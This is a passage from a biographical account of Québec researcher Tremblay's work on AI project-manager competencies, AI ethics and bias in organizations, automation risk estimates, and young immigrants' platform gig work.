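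The Royal Society of Canada elected her a member on 6 September 2022, a first for TÉLUQ. The society, founded in 1882, brings together scholars, artists and scientists, and existing members elect new ones for excellence in their work. Université TÉLUQ (2022) calls membership the highest honour available to a Canadian academic in the arts, letters and sciences. Of the three honours, it is the most independent judgement of her research, since it came from scholars across the country.

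Tremblay is still a professor at TÉLUQ's School of Administrative Sciences and director of the research alliance. According to CareerWise, she is also responsible for the human resources concentration in the bachelor's degree in administration and does consulting and training.

In 2025, Tremblay continued her work on shared offices. Alla, Roume and Tremblay (2025) examined how social economy organizations in Québec combine open-plan offices with hybrid work. She also published on jobs that can't be done from home. She and Sarah Nogues studied whether heavier workloads make Québec schoolteachers want to quit, and she and Anne Gillet wrote about flight attendants.

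## Research on artificial intelligence and platform work, from 2020

In 2020, almost thirty years after the trial of the credit expert system, Tremblay returned to artificial intelligence. Expert systems follow rules taken from a specialist, whereas most newer systems use machine learning, in which a program finds patterns in examples such as past loans. Nobody writes these patterns down, and even the developers may struggle to explain a particular result.

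Tremblay worked mainly with two colleagues at TÉLUQ, Valéry Psyché, a professor of education, and Amina Yagoubi, a postdoctoral researcher. She and Psyché had earlier studied how members of the research alliance shared knowledge, and she and Yagoubi had studied how clothing and technology firms could collaborate on connected clothes. In a 2022 chapter, the three examined the role of technology service providers in Montréal's emerging AI "business ecosystem", the network of firms, research centres and public bodies around the technology.

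Their study of AI project managers, begun in early 2020, addressed a practical problem in the same network. Organizations adopting AI needed people who could connect technical staff with the rest of the business, but most AI courses were for technical staff.

### The study of AI project managers

The team set out to write a competency framework, a structured list of the knowledge and skills that a job requires. Employers could use it to recruit and evaluate managers, and colleges and universities to design courses. In *A Competency Framework for Training of AI Projects Managers* (2023), Psyché, Tremblay, Fatma Miladi and Yagoubi compared four existing frameworks for managers, human resources advisers and computing professionals, none of which covered the management of AI projects.

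Between March and September 2020, the researchers interviewed 25 AI experts, including entrepreneurs, consultants, software suppliers, researchers and people from government ministries. The interviews were semi-structured, meaning they followed a prepared guide but left room for other subjects. The researchers found the interviewees through their own contacts, by word of mouth and mainly through LinkedIn. They also held three focus groups on Zoom, each lasting three hours, with about 20 experts. They continued their documentary research until 2023.

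The researchers used DACUM ("Developing a Curriculum"), a Canadian method from the 1960s, to turn the material into a list of skills. It is based on the idea that experts in a job can describe it better than anyone else. Eleven experts met online for three half-days in a row. Each first wrote down, alone, what a manager "must be able to" do. The group then sorted these statements into families, merged the duplicates and ordered the rest from simple to complex. The researchers added skills from the interviews and from other frameworks.

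DACUM probably works better for an established occupation than for a new one. Researchers have used it to describe the work of foresters, who can draw on years of experience, but in 2020 few people had managed many AI projects. The committee that validated the framework had also been involved from the start, so its approval wasn't an independent test.

### The competency framework

The framework has five categories:

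| Category | Main tasks | Examples of skills |
|---|---|---|
| Project management | Start, plan, carry out, monitor and close an AI project | Study the likely impact; manage costs and risks; pass on lessons to the next project |
| The job and the sector | Develop expertise in the sector and lead its digital transformation | Explain AI in plain terms; find the processes where it could add value |
| AI technology | Define the problem, manage data, understand algorithms, check quality, choose technology and introduce the system | Recognize a problem that AI can solve; check that the data are good |
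| Governance | Oversee the project's data, ethics, legal obligations and cybersecurity | Identify ethical issues at every stage; find the privacy laws that apply |
| Human relations | Work well with others and show personal qualities | Encourage collaboration; think critically; deal with ambiguity |

The project-management category follows a standard division used by the Project Management Institute, and much of it would apply equally to non-AI projects such as building a warehouse. The skills specific to AI are mostly in the technology category. One is translating a business problem into an AI problem. For a dairy, throwing away too much milk is a business problem, and predicting next week's orders from past sales is an AI problem that might help solve it.

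The human-relations category is the least practical. It lists 20 personal qualities, including curiosity, integrity, creativity and the ability to question oneself. Few candidates have all of these, and employers would struggle to test for them. The facilitators also told the experts to avoid the verbs "to know" and "to understand", presumably because such statements are hard to check, but the final list uses both, as in the requirement that managers understand the legislation on AI.

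Suppose an insurance company wants software to rank applicants for claims adjuster jobs. The developers train it on the company's hiring decisions from the previous ten years. They test it on 100 men and 100 women with similar qualifications, and it recommends interviewing 40 of the men but only 22 of the women.

The project manager knows the sector well enough to suspect the cause. The company's branches used to reject people with gaps in their CVs, and more women than men had taken time off to care for children. She has the technical knowledge to see that deleting the applicants' sex from the data won't be enough, because the program can still penalize the gaps. She has the developers remove the gaps too, retrain the program and repeat the test. She draws on governance to find out which laws on discrimination and personal data apply, and on project management to postpone the launch and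 find money for the extra work. She also needs human skills to explain all this to a director who has already announced the launch date.

The framework would help her see what to do, but it doesn't define what gap between men and women is acceptable and can't give her the authority to stop the launch. The developers of the caisse populaire's credit system faced a similar question when they had to choose between the branch's standards and head office's.

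### Bias, surveillance and concentrated power

Tremblay, Psyché and Yagoubi (2023) used the same interviews and focus groups in *La mise en œuvre de l'IA dans les organisations*, an article on whether the use of AI in organizations is compatible with an ethical society. They thought that AI brings benefits, and that its use is compatible with such a society if organizations have binding rules and managers trained to recognize ethical problems.

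The strongest evidence in the article is about bias. One interviewee had built a tool for a financial technology company to assess loan applications. Its training examples came from loans that employees had already approved or refused, and they had often refused applicants with Muslim names. According to the interviewee, the company seemed quite comfortable with this. This is one person's account of one company, but it shows clearly how a program trained on past decisions could learn to repeat their prejudice, even though nobody had written a rule about names.

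The same interviewee warned that correcting one bias may leave or create others. For instance, if the borrowers in the data are all between 18 and 89, the program may behave unpredictably when someone aged 105 applies. Managers therefore have to keep testing a system after its launch.

Another interviewee called current AI a "black box", because users can see the data that go in and the answer that comes out but not how the program produced that answer, and thought people might have moved on to something else in 30 years. Tremblay and colleagues added that more explainable methods were regaining ground in the debate. Since the interviews, though, the industry has mostly moved away from such methods, as the best-known generative systems are very large neural networks whose answers are hard to explain.

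The article's discussion of surveillance relies on other people's research. Some applications that guide employees through their tasks also record how long each task takes and how long the employee is idle. This can cause stress, especially if the employer doesn't explain the purpose. Tremblay and colleagues accept using AI to develop skills or strengthen teams, but oppose using it to gather grounds for punishing employees. They also warn against systems that search employees' social media, which would add to the blurring of work and private life that Tremblay had studied among accountants with smartphones.

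They write that these dangers emerged clearly from the interviews, but none of the passages they quote is about monitoring employees. The choice of interviewees may explain this, since a software supplier can describe biased data from experience but would know less than a warehouse worker about having a program count idle minutes. The study included no separate sample of workers who use these systems or whose jobs the systems might change.

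The article discusses concentrated power only briefly. It quotes a warning by other Québec researchers that AI tends to centralize decisions and power, but doesn't examine a case. A bank's head office, for example, might replace the discretion of loan officers in 50 branches with a single model. This could make decisions more consistent, but any mistake in the model would affect every branch. Tremblay's earlier research on internal labour markets would have been useful here, since loan officers who no longer make decisions may also lose a step towards promotion.

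Tremblay and colleagues recommend that managers make sure that AI decisions respect human rights, data about people are unbiased and design teams are diverse. They want managers and technical staff trained in ethics. They also want someone to enforce the rules, because good intentions have limits and large companies exist mainly to make profits.

### Which jobs might change

Like many researchers at the time, Tremblay and colleagues expected AI to take over simpler, repetitive tasks while people continued to analyse and make decisions. They named manufacturing (26.6%) and retail and wholesale trade (13.4%) as the sectors most at risk of "job losses", compared with 4.2% for education and 2.8% for culture and information.

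They took these figures from *Automation and Job Transformation in Canada* (Frenette and Frank, 2020), a Statistics Canada study that estimated the risk that automation would transform a job, based largely on whether the technology could perform the job's tasks. The study didn't measure job losses. It found that 10.6% of employees were at high risk of transformation, meaning a probability of at least 70%, and another 29.1% were at moderate risk.

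Frenette and Frank started from a 2013 study in which Carl Frey and Michael Osborne, working with specialists in machine learning and engineering, labelled 70 American occupations as automatable or not. Frey and Osborne then used task information to estimate the risk of automation for 702 occupations. Frenette and Frank matched these estimates to 2,267 Canadian employees surveyed in 2016 and adjusted the estimates for 25 tasks, such as selling, negotiating and filling in forms.

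An employer might not automate a job even if the technology exists, because it may lack the money or skilled staff, or a union contract may forbid layoffs. Frenette and Frank therefore warned that a high risk of automation does not necessarily mean a high risk of job loss. Tremblay had herself made much the same point about technology and employment in the 1990s, so the wording of the 2023 article is surprising. The figure for manufacturing is better understood as the share of employees whose jobs technology could substantially change.

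Estimates of how many jobs could feasibly be automated depend heavily on the method. Frey and Osborne put 47% of American workers at high risk, while a later study for the OECD, which took more account of the tasks individual workers do, put the figure at 9%.

Generative AI creates a bigger problem for the old ranking of sectors, making it a poor guide to which jobs AI might change now. Programs that produce text, images and computer code on request reached a mass public with ChatGPT in late 2022, two years after the team's interviews. Frey and Osborne had treated creativity as an obstacle to automation, which may be part of the reason culture and information seemed so safe. But the 2023 ethics article mentions that year's Hollywood strike, in which people in the film industry wanted guarantees that AI would not write scripts or clone their voices and faces.

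Parts of the competency framework are also dated. It mostly assumes that an organization chooses data and trains a system for a particular purpose. Many organizations now buy access to a general-purpose model, and their managers can't inspect all the data used to train it. Employees can also start using a chatbot without an official project or project manager. The skills in law, privacy and ethics are less dated, since an employer is still accountable for a discriminatory hiring decision whether it built the software or rented it.

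Psyché and colleagues had expected technical skills to become outdated quickly. They recommended short courses for people to take throughout their careers, with digital badges for those who passed an exam, and had already used the framework to design a course on project management and digital skills. As university teachers, they had an interest in recommending more training, but the recommendation is reasonable because the field changed so much between their interviews and their articles.

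### Can ethics training make a difference?

Éric Martin (2021) argues in *L'éthique de l'intelligence artificielle, ou la misère de la philosophie 2.0* that AI ethics gives a "veneer" of social acceptability to technologies whose development it never really questions. Martin teaches at a Québec college and writes from the tradition of critical theory, which looks for the sources of domination in the organization of society. His article isn't aimed at Tremblay.

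One of the texts Martin criticizes is the Montréal Declaration of 2018, a list of ten principles for responsible AI that includes well-being, privacy, fairness and democratic participation. The philosopher Marc-Antoine Dilhac launched the project and worked closely with Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher in Montréal. Martin doubts that ethicists can judge an industry independently while helping to introduce its products. He also objects that they take the technology's arrival for granted and try to manage problems such as bias one by one.

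Martin believes that people could control technology democratically and use it to serve life, but only if they replaced the capitalist system that now directs its development. He thinks a charter that leaves this system in place can't offer much protection.

Some of this criticism applies to Tremblay's study. She and her colleagues call the adoption of AI in Québec inevitable, refer to the Montréal Declaration as a guide and took their interviewees from the AI sector. But managers who follow the framework would study a project's impact and whether it is worth doing, and either study could lead them to drop it. The published version has no item on negotiating with a union or consulting the employees whose jobs will change. The omission is odd for an institutionalist, particularly one who had recently proposed that employers and unions negotiate the rules for telework.

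The case for training is more modest than the one Martin attacks. A manager who knows how to test hiring software can prevent some unfair rejections this year, without waiting for a different economic system. But she works for the company that wants the software, and her training won't help much if the director can ignore her. In the insurance example, she would be in a much stronger position if the law required the company to test for discrimination before launch. Such a law fits the article's call for enforceable rules and answers part of Martin's objection, but not his larger one about who decides which technologies to develop.

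### Well-being at work and platform jobs

Tremblay continued to work on AI with Psyché. *Les compétences à développer pour la gestion de projets en IA* (Psyché, Tremblay and Payen Jean Baptiste, 2024) is again about the skills of project managers, this time divided between what managers contribute themselves and what others contribute.

TÉLUQ also lists two book chapters from 2024. Psyché and Tremblay wrote one on how AI is transforming organizations, occupations and skills. In the other, Psyché, Valérie Payen and Tremblay analysed digital well-being and AI at work, looking at factors that increase or reduce people's ability to act. A scheduling program could increase that ability by letting a nurse swap shifts easily, or reduce it by changing her shifts at short notice and leaving her no one to appeal to.

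In 2025 Tremblay and 18 co-authors, led by Dominique Michaud, published an article on using AI and immersive technology to support social interaction at work. Its title describes a workplace designed "by and for" neurodivergent employees, a group that includes autistic people. TÉLUQ lists two conference papers from the same year on AI and the training or employment of autistic workers.

Tremblay's research on platform work also concerns people whose jobs depend directly on software. Statistics Canada's *Working in the gig economy* defines gig work as short-term jobs or tasks that don't guarantee steady work and require workers to take specific steps to stay employed. Some gig work is done through digital platforms, such as an app that connects a restaurant, a customer and a courier.

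In 2023 Hamed Motaghi, J. B. Ntakirutimana, Tremblay and S. Hashemi published a chapter on how digital transport services affect individuals and organizations. In 2024 Tremblay and Marie Hélène Yao published an article on young immigrants' experience of on-demand work in Québec.

For *Digital Mobility and Young Immigrants in Quebec* (2025), Tremblay, Bouzidi and Motaghi interviewed 21 young immigrants about working through platforms such as Uber, Uber Eats, Skip the Dishes and DoorDash, to understand the workers' profiles, conditions and difficulties. They noted that young immigrants still have poorer job opportunities than people born in Canada, and that the apps offer income from work that can fit around studies and family life.

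Flexible hours don't necessarily give workers much control over the work. Tremblay had found something similar among freelance IT workers, whose clients often decided how they did their jobs. A courier may be free to log off before an exam, but the platform company still decides which orders to offer and how much to pay. Interviews with 21 people can't show how common any particular experience is, or how many workers would choose the apps if they had better offers. If employers don't recognize a newcomer's foreign diploma, she may take delivery work mainly because it is available, even if she also likes the hours.
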